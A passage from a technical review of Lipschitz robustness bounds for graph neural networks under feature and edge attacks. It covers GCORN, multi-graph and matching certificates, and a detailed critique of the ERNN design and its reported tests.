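| Symmetric normalization | 1 | 2.11 |
| Mean | 1.59 | 1 |

Replacing each node's value with the mean of its own and its neighbours' values cannot increase the largest change at any node, but it can increase the total change across all nodes. For example, if only the centre of a star graph with nine leaves changes, each leaf takes on half of that change.

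Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, measure change by its largest value at any node. They prove that networks with fixed weights that aggregate by mean, maximum or minimum have a Lipschitz bound that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Networks that aggregate by plain sum have such a bound only if node degrees are limited. The paper also shows that networks that start from random node features and have a size-independent bound cannot approximate every function of graphs to a given accuracy at all graph sizes.

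#### Certificates for nodes and for whole graphs

With symmetric normalization and weights of norm 1, the margin certificate applies to each node's scores, but the perturbation includes changes at other nodes. In an L-layer network, only nodes within L steps of a node can affect its scores. Suppose a two-layer network has a margin of 0.7 at a node, and 25 nodes, including that node, lie within two steps. The certified radius is 0.49 for all 25 changes together. Since 25 changes of equal size have a total length of five times that size, the decision holds if no node changes by more than about 0.099.

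To classify a whole graph, a network also has to combine the outputs of the graph's n nodes. Summing them has a Lipschitz constant of √n, while averaging them has a constant of 1/√n. For a protein graph with 39 nodes, the sum can amplify a change by a factor of up to 6.2, and the average shrinks every change to at most 0.16 of its length. Dividing the sum by √n gives a constant of 1.

### Changing the edges

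A feature perturbation enters a GCN once, at the input. A changed edge alters Ã, which every layer uses. Let Ã′ be the graph matrix after the attack, and let ΔÃ = Ã′ − Ã. If a layer receives H on the original graph and H′ on the altered one, message passing produces the difference

Ã′H′ − ÃH = ΔÃH + Ã′(H′ − H).

The first term is the new disturbance from the altered edges, and the second carries forward the difference from earlier layers.

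Suppose that every graph matrix and weight matrix has norm at most 1, that φ(0) = 0, and that the layers have no biases. No layer can then lengthen the signal, so ‖H‖ is at most ‖X‖, where X is the table of input features. The first term is therefore at most ‖ΔÃ‖‖X‖, and the second is no longer than the difference that entered the layer. The difference starts at zero because the features have not changed. Each layer adds at most ‖ΔÃ‖‖X‖, so by induction the output change after L layers is at most

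L ‖ΔÃ‖ ‖X‖.

Kenlay and colleagues proved this bound for GCNs with ReLU, with the product of the weight norms as an extra factor.

The bound grows with both the depth and the size of the features. Doubling all the features doubles the possible effect of a changed edge, since the edge carries messages twice as large. Biases cancel when only the features change, but they matter when edges change because they can increase the norm of the signal that later layers send along those edges. A valid bound therefore replaces ‖X‖ with the largest signal norm in any layer.

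Both outputs have length at most ‖X‖, so they differ by at most 2‖X‖, and the bound is informative only if L‖ΔÃ‖ is below 2. Adding a single edge can make L‖ΔÃ‖ a large fraction of 2. Two nodes without any edges have the identity as their graph matrix. Joining them turns all four entries into ½, a change of norm 1. If their features are 1 and −1, message passing now gives both nodes zero.

#### Edges between well-connected nodes

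Kenlay and colleagues express ‖ΔÃ‖ in terms of degrees. They study a rewiring that removes the edges u–v and u′–v′ and adds u–u′ and v–v′, so every node keeps its degree. Their bound is the largest value over all nodes of

2R / √((d + 1)(δ + 1)),

where R is the number of rewirings at the node, d is its degree, and δ is the smallest degree among the nodes it loses or gains as neighbours. For one rewiring among four nodes of equal degree, the bound is exact. It gives 0.5 for degree 3 and 0.02 for degree 99. An attacker therefore does the most damage by concentrating changes on one node or by rewiring nodes with few neighbours. Giving the self-loops more weight reduces the effect, but each node then also takes less from its neighbours.

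Even a small ‖ΔÃ‖ can give a useless bound on a large graph. The citation network Cora has 2,708 nodes, so if every node's feature vector has length 1, ‖X‖ is about 52. One rewiring among nodes of degree 3 gives ‖ΔÃ‖ = 0.5, and the bound for a two-layer network is then 2 × 0.5 × 52 = 52, as large as ‖X‖ itself.

A closer calculation removes much of this slack, because only the signals at the four rewired nodes matter. Suppose every node has degree d. Message passing then takes averages, so no node's signal exceeds length 1, and the four signals together have length at most 2. The bound becomes L × 2/(d + 1) × 2 = 4L/(d + 1). With two layers, this is 2 for degree 3 and 0.08 for degree 99. A node's scores also have length at most 1, so its margin cannot exceed √2, and a certificate is possible only if the bound is below 1. With two layers, this requires a degree of at least 8, whereas the average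 in Cora is just under 4.

Unlike this rewiring, adding or removing an edge changes the degrees of its two nodes, which rescales all their other edges. A lemma in *ASEHybrid* (2026) bounds the resulting change in the graph matrix when the largest and smallest degrees differ by at most a fixed factor. Adding or removing K edges then changes the matrix by at most a constant times K divided by the smallest degree. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Cao, Li and colleagues bound how much worse adversarially trained GCNs do on new data than on training data, and their bound similarly involves dividing by the smallest degree. It grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they recommend a normalized graph matrix to slow this growth.

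#### The height and slope of a graph filter

A graph filter explains why depth matters for edges but not for features. It is a sum of repeated message-passing steps, θ₀X + θ₁ÃX + θ₂Ã²X + …, and it multiplies the part of the signal along each eigenvector of Ã by

g(λ) = θ₀ + θ₁λ + θ₂λ² + …,

where λ is the eigenvalue. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, show that the filter's Lipschitz constant for feature changes is the largest absolute value of g at the graph's eigenvalues. Its response to edge changes depends instead on how steep g is, since changing the graph moves the eigenvalues.

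For L rounds of message passing without weights, g(λ) = λᴸ. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, |g(λ)| never exceeds 1, but the slope of g at λ = 1 is L, the same factor as in the edge bound. Averaging each node's features with the result of one round gives g(λ) = ½ + ½λ, which has the same maximum of 1 but a slope of ½.

Arghal and colleagues limit the height of every filter during training. If the graph can change, they apply the limit at a random sample of possible eigenvalues, so it holds with high probability, not certainty. Their correction step limits a transformed version of the heights, so the actual heights can exceed the limit by a factor of up to √K, where K is the number of coefficients in a filter. A strict certificate would therefore require measuring the actual heights after training.

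The slope condition is more complicated for perturbations that are larger in densely connected parts of a graph. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) shows that a filter must then be almost flat at large eigenvalues to remain stable, so it cannot distinguish signals there. Activation functions help by moving some of the signal to small eigenvalues, where the filter can vary quickly. The analysis treats two graphs as identical if they differ only in the order of their nodes. Kenlay and colleagues keep the order fixed, which they consider more suitable for a social network, where each node stands for a particular user.

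### GCORN: a graph network with orthonormal weights

In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) derived bounds, for both kinds of attack, on the probability γ that a perturbation of size at most ε moves the output by more than a threshold σ. They used these bounds to design GCORN, a GCN with nearly orthonormal weight matrices.

For feature attacks, Theorem 4.1 gives

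γ = ‖W₁‖ ··· ‖W_L‖ ε ŵ / σ

in the ∞-norm. Here ŵ is the largest sum of normalized walks from any node. A walk follows edges from node to node and may return to nodes it has already visited. Its normalized value is the product of the entries of Ã along the way, so steps between high-degree nodes contribute little. Abbahaddou and colleagues give the length of the walks as L − 1, although a change takes one step in each of the L layers. For a single layer on the star, the one-step walks from the centre add up to 0.1 + 9 × 0.22, or 2.11, as in the table above.

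For edge attacks, Theorem 4.2 gives

γ = ‖W₁‖ ··· ‖W_L‖ ‖X‖ ε (1 + L ‖W₁‖ ··· ‖W_L‖) / σ.

The feature bound has neither the factor L nor ‖X‖. With weights of norm 1, the edge theorem corresponds to an output change of (L + 1)ε‖X‖, slightly more than the bound of Kenlay and colleagues. These two edge bounds differ much more for other weights. The table compares them for three layers, in units of ‖ΔÃ‖‖X‖.

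| Norm of each weight matrix | Kenlay and colleagues | Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | not covered |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 200 |

The proof of Theorem 4.2 assumes norms of at least 1, so the theorem does not cover the first row.

Both theorems use Markov's inequality to turn a strict limit on the output change into a probability bound, which loses information. If the output can move by at most 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, the output never crosses the threshold, but Markov's inequality shows only that the probability of crossing it is at most 50%. A small γ also does not protect against an attacker, who will look for the rare perturbation that works. The strict limits inside the proofs are therefore more useful for certificates than the theorems themselves.

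Abbahaddou and colleagues also extend the analysis to graph isomorphism networks, which add up neighbours' features without normalization. The bound for these networks contains a term that stays positive even when ε is zero and the input is unchanged, so it cannot certify small perturbations.

#### Tests under attack

In every forward pass, GCORN divides its weight matrices by their spectral norms and then applies Björck iteration to them. Abbahaddou and colleagues tested it on node classification in citation and co-author networks. All the models had two message-passing layers followed by a small ordinary network, and they ran each experiment ten times. The table gives accuracy on Cora in percent.

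| Attack on Cora | Ordinary GCN | GCN with Parseval penalty | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features: random noise, scale 0.5 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Features: random noise, scale 1 | 41.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Features: gradient attack | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Features: Nettack | 60.9 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| Edges: Mettack | 73.0 | 71.9 | 77.3 |
| Edges: gradient attack | 76.7 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Edges: DICE | 74.9 | 79.7 | 78.9 |

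The edge attacks could change a number of edges equal to 10% of the total. Nettack attacked only 40 chosen nodes, so a difference of 0.8 points corresponds to less than one node on average.

Compared with four other defences, GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of feature attack and dataset. Its gains over an ordinary GCN were much smaller on the largest dataset, OGBN-Arxiv, where accuracy under the gradient attack rose only from 67.5% to 68.1%.

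Under edge attacks, GCORN came first in 8 of 12 combinations. It did worst on PubMed, a network of medical papers. Under Mettack it reached 71.8% there, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard, a defence that prunes suspicious edges. Under DICE it reached 78.1%, slightly below the ordinary GCN's 79.4%. This fits the theory, since orthonormal weights prevent a disturbance from growing between layers but do not stop the altered edges from adding a new disturbance in every layer.

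Abbahaddou and colleagues also combined Mettack with random noise in the features. GCORN again did best on all four datasets. On CoraML, another citation network, it scored 77.4%, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary GCN. The strength of this attack is hard to judge, because the ordinary GCN scored higher on Cora under the combination (76.7%) than under Mettack alone (73.0%).

The constraint had little effect on accuracy on unaltered data. On Cora, GCORN scored 78.8% and the ordinary GCN 79.2%. More exact versions of the iteration raised GCORN's score to 80.8% but increased its training time from 4.8 to 10.9 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the ordinary GCN. In tests on whole graphs from PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, GCORN raised accuracy from 73.4% to 74.1% on unaltered data and from 56.7% to 65.4% under a gradient attack.

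These figures measure accuracy under particular attacks. Abbahaddou and colleagues also reported certified accuracy, but that guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, not the Lipschitz bound. On Cora, GCORN's certified accuracy was higher than the ordinary GCN's at every radius they tested.

### Other constrained graph networks

Lipschitz bounds can also guide training without fixing the norm of every layer. *Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks* (Jia, Zou and colleagues, 2023) derived upper bounds for three common architectures and penalized large values during training. The penalty improved accuracy under random noise, and adding it to existing defences consistently improved their results under attack.

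In *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues (2024) limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A layer acting on n nodes with d features each can be written as a single matrix with (nd)² entries. Juvina and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the graph to shrink these matrices by a factor of n², which is more than seven million for Cora.

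The eigenvalues of Ã make it possible to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a layer that computes HW₀ + ÃHW₁, with separate weights for a node and its neighbours. Along an eigenvector of Ã with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies by the matrix W₀ + λW₁. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of these matrices, which always occurs at the smallest or largest eigenvalue, so it can be found from just two d × d matrices. The addition rule gives only the upper bound ‖W₀‖ + ‖W₁‖. Juvina and colleagues defend only against changes to features and keep the edges fixed.

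Limits on each layer can also make deep graph networks easier to train. In *Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), test accuracy stayed fairly constant up to 512 layers with a limit of 1 or 0.25 per layer, but not with a limit of 4. These experiments did not involve attacks. The residual connections in the tested networks are important, because a limit of 0.25 would make the output of a plain deep network almost independent of its input.

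### Two linked graphs as one

Suppose two social networks have graph matrices Ã₁ and Ã₂, and some of their accounts are already known to belong to the same people. A matrix B records these links, with a 1 for each known pair. The following argument is an original derivation from the bounds for single graphs, not a published theorem. It treats both networks as one graph with the block matrix

M = [ Ã₁  B ; Bᵀ  Ã₂ ],

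where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The diagonal blocks pass messages within each network, and B and its transpose pass them across.

Normalizing each network separately does not guarantee that the combined matrix M has norm at most 1. If each account has at most one link, the link matrix B has norm at most 1, but the norm of M can still reach 2. This happens when two identical networks have every account linked to its counterpart, because each node then receives a full-strength message from its own network and another from its counterpart. Three such layers could amplify a perturbation eightfold.

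Designers could normalize the combined graph as a whole, which brings the norm back to 1. They could also multiply the diagonal blocks by 1 − α and the links by α, with α between 0 and 1. The norm is then at most (1 − α) + α = 1. In this weighted version, with α = 0.2 and weight matrices of norm 1, a feature change of length 1 in the first network has the following effects:

| Layers | Largest change in the first network | Largest change in the second network |
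|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

After one layer, the change reaches only the linked accounts in the second network, and after two it also reaches their neighbours. The limit for each network approaches 0.5 as layers are added.

Edge changes in the first network take one layer longer to reach the second, because they first have to alter the signal in the first network. The second network is unchanged after one layer. In units of ‖ΔÃ₁‖‖X‖, it changes by at most 0.16 after two layers and 0.42 after three. The bound for the first network is 1.98 after three layers, because the altered edges act again at every layer. A smaller α slows the spread, but it also reduces what one network can learn from the other.

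With joint normalization, a changed edge also affects the links directly. Giving an account a new friend raises its degree, which lowers the weight of its link to the other network. An attacker who can forge links has a more direct route between the networks, since a false link passes messages between two unrelated accounts in every layer.

The graphs may also share one set of nodes, such as films joined by different measures of similarity. *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators* (2024) studies this case and, during training, limits how much the network can amplify changes. Its experiments include a film recommendation system. Averaging the messages from the different graphs, instead of adding them, keeps a layer's Lipschitz bound at 1.

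### When a match survives

In graph matching, the model has to find the missing links between the two graphs, so messages cannot pass along them. The graphs are connected only through a shared embedding space, where the model pairs each node of the first graph with the nearest node of the second. The margin certificate does not apply directly because the pairing depends on distances, not on a fixed set of scores.

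The following certificate is also an original derivation. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network computes each node's position from that node's input alone, and an attacker changes the input of node i by δ. The position of i then moves by at most ‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality, its distance to its match grows by at most ‖δ‖, and its distance to any other candidate shrinks by at most ‖δ‖. The match therefore survives if

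(distance to the second-nearest candidate) − (distance to the nearest) > 2‖δ‖.

For example, distances of 1.0 and 1.5 give a certified radius of 0.25. If the attacker can also move every candidate by up to η, the gap between the distances must exceed 2(‖δ‖ + η).

The worst case requires i to lie directly between the two candidates. A sharper rule uses the distance from i to the plane halfway between them, which is

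(D₂² − D₁²) / (2c),

where D₁ and D₂ are the two distances from i and c is the distance between the candidates. If c = 1 in the example, the radius rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The rule has to check every rival, since the second-nearest candidate does not always give the smallest radius, and it assumes that the candidates stay still.

#### How many edges the certificate can cover

Suppose the input for each node is its row of the adjacency matrix, as in Zhang's work. Adding or removing k edges at node i then changes that input by a distance of √k in the 2-norm, so the gap between the two nearest candidates must exceed 2√k to guarantee that the match stays the same.

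By the triangle inequality, the gap is at most the distance between the network's outputs for the two candidates. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, that distance is at most the distance between the candidates' rows. If the candidates have 20 neighbours each and none in common, their rows differ in 40 places, so the gap is at most √40, or about 6.32. The condition 2√k < √40 means k < 10, so the certificate covers at most nine edge changes, however well the network was trained.

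For two candidates of degree d with m neighbours in common, the certificate holds only if the number of changes is below (d − m)/2. If candidates of degree 20 share 15 neighbours, it covers at most two changes. If both candidates have degree 2, it covers none. Nodes in the crowded regions that Zhang's attack exploits therefore tend to have small gaps. The sharper rule can certify more changes, but only if node i is on the opposite side of its match from the rival.

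Each edge added or removed at i also changes one entry in the row of the node at its other end, in the same graph. That node is guaranteed to keep its own match only if its gap exceeds 2.

Many matching models compute positions by message passing, so the position of i also depends on its neighbours. The certificate must therefore bound how far all the changes together can move i. For edge changes in a GCN with norm-one matrices and no biases, this bound is L‖ΔÃ‖‖X‖, so the gap must exceed 2L‖ΔÃ‖‖X‖ if the attacker alters only the first graph.

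## ERNN: a 1-Lipschitz design for several graphs, and how it was tested

ERNN, which Zhao and colleagues designed for learning on several graphs, uses a plain fully connected network instead of message passing. The network processes each node's row of the adjacency matrix separately, so adding or removing an edge directly changes only the rows of the two nodes it connects. The design first appeared in *Expressive 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks for Robust Multiple Graph Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, and Zijie Zhang later included it as a chapter of a dissertation.

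For graph matching, training minimizes the squared distance between the network's outputs for each known pair of nodes. For graph classification, it minimizes a standard classification loss.

Reading rows directly makes matching difficult because the same column stands for different nodes in the two graphs, so two accounts with the same friends can have their 1s in different places. The rows can also differ in length, and in one pair of test graphs they have 10,900 and 11,113 entries. Zhang does not explain how one network handles this, or how ERNN combines the rows of a whole graph into a single label.

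### The case for slopes other than one

Two earlier 1-Lipschitz designs, GroupSort and BCOP, keep the norm of every weight matrix and the slope of every activation function at 1. ERNN's designers argue that this makes the network less expressive than an unconstrained one. They also expect a single fixed setting to work poorly on some graphs, because graphs differ in size, density and number of edges per node.

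ERNN therefore fixes only the product of the two factors. The activation function before layer *l* has slope K₍l₎, and the weight matrix of layer *l* has norm 1/K₍l₎. The first weight matrix has norm 1. The product bound is then

1 · K₂ · (1/K₂) · K₃ · (1/K₃) ··· = 1.

If K = 2, the activation function can double a change, and the next weight matrix then halves it. The designers want K to adapt to the layer and the input graphs.

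#### The weights

Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix W. ERNN multiplies it by K, finds the nearest orthogonal matrix, and divides the result by K. To find the nearest orthogonal matrix it uses the polar decomposition, which writes an invertible square matrix A as an orthogonal matrix times a symmetric one with positive eigenvalues. The orthogonal factor is

A(AᵀA)^(−1/2).

For the matrix with rows (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6), this factor is the identity, so with K = 2 the layer uses half the identity matrix. Multiplying A by K first makes no difference, because K cancels in the formula.

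ERNN approximates the orthogonal factor with three or four steps of an iterative algorithm, which starts with matrix inversions and then switches to matrix products, which take less computation. A basic inversion step replaces each singular value σ by the average of σ and 1/σ. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 5.05, 2.62, 1.50 and 1.08 in four steps, approaching 1 from above. Fast versions rescale the matrix to speed this up, and a final step with matrix products brings values near 1 down to at most 1. A certificate would still have to use the measured norms, since the number of steps alone doesn't guarantee the bound.

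Zhang requires a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, which is impossible in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs. For example, a matrix that turns 10,900 numbers into 100 has 10,900 columns, but at most 100 of them can be perpendicular to one another. Applying the same method to the transpose gives perpendicular rows of length 1, which also keeps the spectral norm at 1.

#### The Weibull activation

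The activation function comes from the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long components last before they fail. In ERNN it has two parts:

- f(z) = Kz for z below a shift μ
- f(z) = Σₜ [1 − exp(−((z − μₜ)/λₜ)^αₜ)] for z at or above the shift

Each of the T curves in the sum starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the sum levels off at T. The scale λ controls how quickly a curve rises, and the shape α controls how it starts.

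ERNN's formula comes from an analogy between the spread of a perturbation through the layers and the gradual failure of a machine's parts, but the Lipschitz bound depends only on the formula's slope. For chosen values of α and μ, λ is found numerically so that the steepest unit in the layer has a slope of exactly K.

### Whether K makes the network more expressive

Zhang states a lower and an upper limit for K, with proofs in the paper's appendix. According to the lower limit, an ERNN in which every K is above 1 is more expressive than a GroupSort network. The upper limit concerns how closely ERNN can imitate an ordinary ReLU network. The checks of ERNN's theory below are original calculations unless they name a source.

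The lower limit conflicts with a one-line identity. For any weight matrix W and activation function f,

W f(z) = (KW)(f(z)/K).

Both sides compute the same function, but the left side has a matrix of norm 1/K and an activation function of slope K, while on the right side the norm and slope are both 1. Every ERNN is therefore a network with K = 1 in all layers and a rescaled activation function, so raising K cannot by itself increase the set of functions it can represent. If ERNN can represent a function that another network cannot, the reason must be the shape of its activation function.

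The upper limit requires each layer's output to stay within a distance ε of the output of the corresponding layer in the ReLU network. Ignoring biases, it says that

K ≤ (size of ERNN's activation output) / (size of the ReLU layer's output − ε).

If these sizes are 6 and 5, and ε = 1, then K can be at most 6/4 = 1.5. Doubling the activation function and halving the next weight matrix leaves the network unchanged, but the formula now allows K up to 3. The inequality is correct, but it limits only how small ERNN's signal may be after division by K. K itself can still take any value. The upper limit also requires that K not exceed the steepest slope of the activation function, which is true by definition.

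Adapting K to the input graphs also undermines the guarantee, because the composition rule compares the outputs of one fixed function at two inputs. If the network recalculated K or λ for every input, an attacker who changed the graph would also change the function, and the product bound would not cover that change. K can safely differ between layers or datasets, as long as it is fixed before the attack.

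### Checking the Weibull curve

At the shift μ, the straight part of the activation function reaches Kμ while the Weibull part starts at 0, so the two meet only if μ = 0. With K = 1.5 and μ = 0.2, the function jumps from 0.3 down to 0. A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay 0.3 apart.

The shape α matters too. The table gives the average slope of a single Weibull curve with λ = 1 between the shift and a point just above it.

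| Distance above the shift | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.000001 | 999.5 | 1.0 | 0.000001 |

For α below 1, the slope grows without limit near the shift, so the function again has no Lipschitz constant. The guarantee therefore fails in the case Zhang uses to motivate the design, a failure rate that falls over time, because the failure rate in a Weibull distribution falls exactly when α is below 1.

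With α of at least 1, the slope is bounded, but the method of choosing λ can still allow too steep a slope. Suppose a single curve has α = 1 and μ = 0, and the steepest unit for some input is at z = 0.2. Giving that unit a slope of K = 1.5 requires a λ of about 0.41, which makes the slope at z = 0 equal to 1/λ, or about 2.4. Another input with a unit near zero would have this steeper slope there, while the next weight matrix still divides only by 1.5. The bound for this pair of steps is then about 1.6 instead of 1, and ten such pairs would raise the product bound to more than 100.

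The problem is easy to fix. With μ = 0, α = 1 and λ = T/K for all T curves, the slope is exactly K below zero and falls steadily above it. After division by K, the activation function is

- z for z below 0
- c(1 − exp(−z/c)) for z at or above 0, where c = T/K.

This function is continuous and 1-Lipschitz. For c = 1, it is the mirror image of ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. K can affect results because a larger K lowers the ceiling c.

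The repaired function always rises and acts on each entry separately, so the linearity theorem in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* applies to it. A network with this function can therefore have full slope almost everywhere only if the network is linear. ERNN's designers cite the theorem as a reason to avoid ReLU and other common activation functions. Bohang Zhang (2022) explains in *Expressive Power of Lipschitz Neural Networks* that the theorem holds in every p-norm, so changing the norm does not help.

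### One edge, measured in the ∞-norm

Zijie Zhang states ERNN's bound in the ∞-norm, but making a matrix orthogonal controls its 2-norm. An orthogonal matrix with 100 columns can have an ∞-norm of up to 10, because a row with a 2-norm of 1 can contain 100 entries of size 0.1. Three such layers would have a product bound of 1,000 in the ∞-norm and 1 in the 2-norm. With the repaired activation function and accurate orthogonalization, ERNN is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm, but the construction does not establish the ∞-norm bound that Zhang states.

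Even if it did, the bound would help little against changed edges, because any two different rows of zeros and ones are at distance 1 in the ∞-norm. Adding one friend to an account therefore counts as much as replacing all its friends, and a guarantee that covers one changed edge must cover every possible row.

This rules out a certificate for matching. Under the earlier condition, a match survives if the gap between the distances to the two nearest candidates exceeds twice the size of the perturbation. A one-edge perturbation has size 1, so the gap must exceed 2. But the gap cannot exceed the distance between the two candidates' rows, which is 1.

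Classification has the same problem. In the ∞-norm, certifying one changed edge requires a margin above 2. Moving from one graph to any other changes each score by at most 1, so the gap between two scores changes by at most 2. A network can therefore certify a changed edge for even one graph only if it gives all graphs the same label. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, show that for any data made of zeros and ones, some 1-Lipschitz classifier achieves a certified radius of 1/2 in the ∞-norm, but covering a changed edge would take a radius of 1.

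#### A limit on all the edges together

ERNN's designers also claim that their networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in the ∞-norm. A short argument shows that no networks with ∞-norm constraints and an activation function that acts on each entry separately can do this.

Flipping one entry in a row of the adjacency matrix changes the weighted sum in a first-layer unit by the absolute value of one weight. The sizes of the changes from flipping each entry separately add up to at most 1, because the absolute values of the unit's weights do. An activation function with a slope of at most 1 cannot enlarge these changes. Each unit in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the absolute values of its weights also add up to at most 1, so the sizes of its changes do too. In a graph with 10,900 nodes, adding or removing one edge at a node therefore changes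 a score by less than 0.0001 on average.

Now let the target function be the maximum of d entries, which is 1 if a node has at least one neighbour among d chosen nodes and 0 otherwise. This function is 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm. Starting from no neighbours, each of the d flips changes it from 0 to 1, so the responses add up to d, where the network is allowed only 1. If the network is never wrong by more than e, each of its responses must be at least 1 − 2e, so d(1 − 2e) ≤ 1 and

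e ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2d).

Bohang Zhang and colleagues proved this bound, which also holds for the second-largest entry, the third-largest, and so on. The error is at least 0.25 for two entries and at least 0.495 for 100. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of 0.5, so with 100 entries no network of this kind can do much better.

A GroupSort network with enough layers can sort the entries, so it can compute the maximum exactly. This contradicts the claims that ERNN is universal and more expressive than GroupSort. Both contradictions concern the ∞-norm, which Zijie Zhang uses in the theorems. They don't show how well a trained ERNN with a 2-norm bound works in practice.

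### Tests on graph classification

ERNN's designers tested classification on three sets of molecules, BZR_MD, MUTAG and BZR. They trained each model on 30% of the graphs and tested it on the rest, after an attack called RL-S2V had changed 5% of the edges. RL-S2V, which Dai and colleagues developed, learns by trial and error which edges to change. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

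| Model | Type | BZR_MD | MUTAG | BZR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | No defence | 54.1 | 68.1 | 77.9 |
| Pro-GNN | Defence for node classification | 63.1 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| GRAND | Defence for node classification | 53.2 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| GCN-SVD | Filter that cleans the graph | 64.8 | 65.3 | 76.7 |
| RoboGraph | Defence for graph classification | 66.7 | 64.4 | 79.0 |
| GraphCL | Defence for graph classification | 65.2 | 54.5 | 80.8 |
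| GroupSort | 1-Lipschitz network | 54.7 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| BCOP | 1-Lipschitz network | 58.2 | 57.0 | 74.1 |
| ERNN | 1-Lipschitz network | 69.1 | 78.8 | 82.0 |

ERNN came first on all three datasets, but two of its leads were small. The test sets held about 214 of BZR_MD's 306 graphs, 132 of MUTAG's 188 and 284 of BZR's 405. ERNN beat the next-best model by about five graphs on BZR_MD, 14 on MUTAG and three on BZR. An accuracy near 82% measured on 284 graphs has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, nearly twice ERNN's lead on BZR. Zhang does not report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

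A second measure, the root-mean-square error, adds little because, with two classes labelled 0 and 1, it is the square root of the error rate. ERNN's error rate on MUTAG is 21.2%, whose square root is 0.460, close to the reported root-mean-square error of 0.461.

The classes are also uneven. About 66% of the molecules in MUTAG and 79% of those in BZR belong to the larger class, so a model could reach those scores by always choosing that class. Most of the defences in the table do no better than this on MUTAG or BZR.

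GroupSort and BCOP scored lower than PAN, which has no defence, on two of the three datasets. They may have done worse because neither was made for graphs. A 1-Lipschitz constraint was therefore not enough for a model to do well in this test. ERNN's advantage over GroupSort and BCOP may come from its activation function or from better tuning, but the theory does not explain it.

The table also lacks results on unaltered graphs, so readers cannot tell whether ERNN loses less accuracy under attack or is simply a better classifier of these molecules. The attack was mild, since 5% of the edges is about one edge in an average MUTAG graph and two in an average BZR graph. The comparison with Pro-GNN and GRAND is especially uncertain because those models label single nodes, and ERNN's designers averaged the node labels within each graph to use them here.

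### Tests on graph matching

The matching tests used two pairs of internet graphs, AS and CAIDA, and a pair of co-author graphs, DBLP. Each graph had between about 11,000 and 28,000 nodes. The measure was Hits@1, the share of nodes whose top-ranked candidate was the correct match. ERNN's designers used three attacks:

- RND adds and removes edges at random.
- NEA alters a graph to disrupt models that learn a position for each node.
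- GMA, which comes from the same research group as ERNN, targets graph matching.

The GMA attack, described earlier, pushes nodes into crowded regions of their graphs. It also learns good starting points for its search, because a search that starts from the unaltered graph can get stuck before it finds a harmful change. In Zhang's tests, the crowding alone did more damage than the search alone, and the two together did the most. On DBLP, changing 5% of the edges with GMA raised the mismatch rate of the matching model DGMC from 63.2% to 80.7%, while random changes raised it to 68.8%.

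With 30% of the known pairs used for training and 5% of the edges changed, ERNN scored above 24.9% on AS, 35.2% on CAIDA and 17.5% on DBLP under all three attacks. These were the highest scores among the versions of ERNN tested. With up to 25% of the edges changed, ERNN also did better than eight other models in most tests, but most of its matches were wrong. In another test, 30% of the edges on AS were changed and the amount of training data was varied. ERNN had a clear advantage once at least 10% of the known pairs were available, but its score could be as low as about 5%.

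Six of the eight competitors were ordinary matching algorithms without any defence, and the other two were GroupSort and BCOP. The designers knew of no other open-source defence for matching. Three of the six, REGAL, CONE-Align and G-CREWE, do not learn from known pairs, so they are at a disadvantage even without an attack.

Zhang attributes some of ERNN's results to resilience against poisoning, so the models may also have trained on the altered graphs. ERNN's Lipschitz bound does not cover how such training changes the weights, so good results here would not confirm the bound.

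#### Taking ERNN apart

ERNN's designers also tested three simpler versions. One fixed K at 1, one replaced the Weibull activation with ReLU, and one was an ordinary network with no constraints. The full ERNN did best, the version with K = 1 usually came next, and the version with ReLU did better than the unconstrained network. In a separate comparison of activation functions, the Weibull activation beat ReLU and Leaky ReLU, which beat sigmoid and tanh.

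As a fixed K was raised from 1 to 2.5, matching improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. A larger K makes the weights smaller, but it also makes the slope of the activation function larger, which exactly offsets the change. This is true during training too, because the nearest orthogonal matrix to KW does not depend on K. The results therefore can't be explained by Zhang's suggestion that a very large K makes the weights too small for signals to pass through. The differences must come from something else that changes with K, such as the ceiling T/K of the rescaled Weibull curve, or from chance. Changing the ceiling directly while keeping K at 1 would separate these explanations.

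#### Estimated Lipschitz constants

| Network | AS | CAIDA | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2,880 | 1,530 | 1,260 |
| ERNN | 0.910 | 0.968 | 0.955 |

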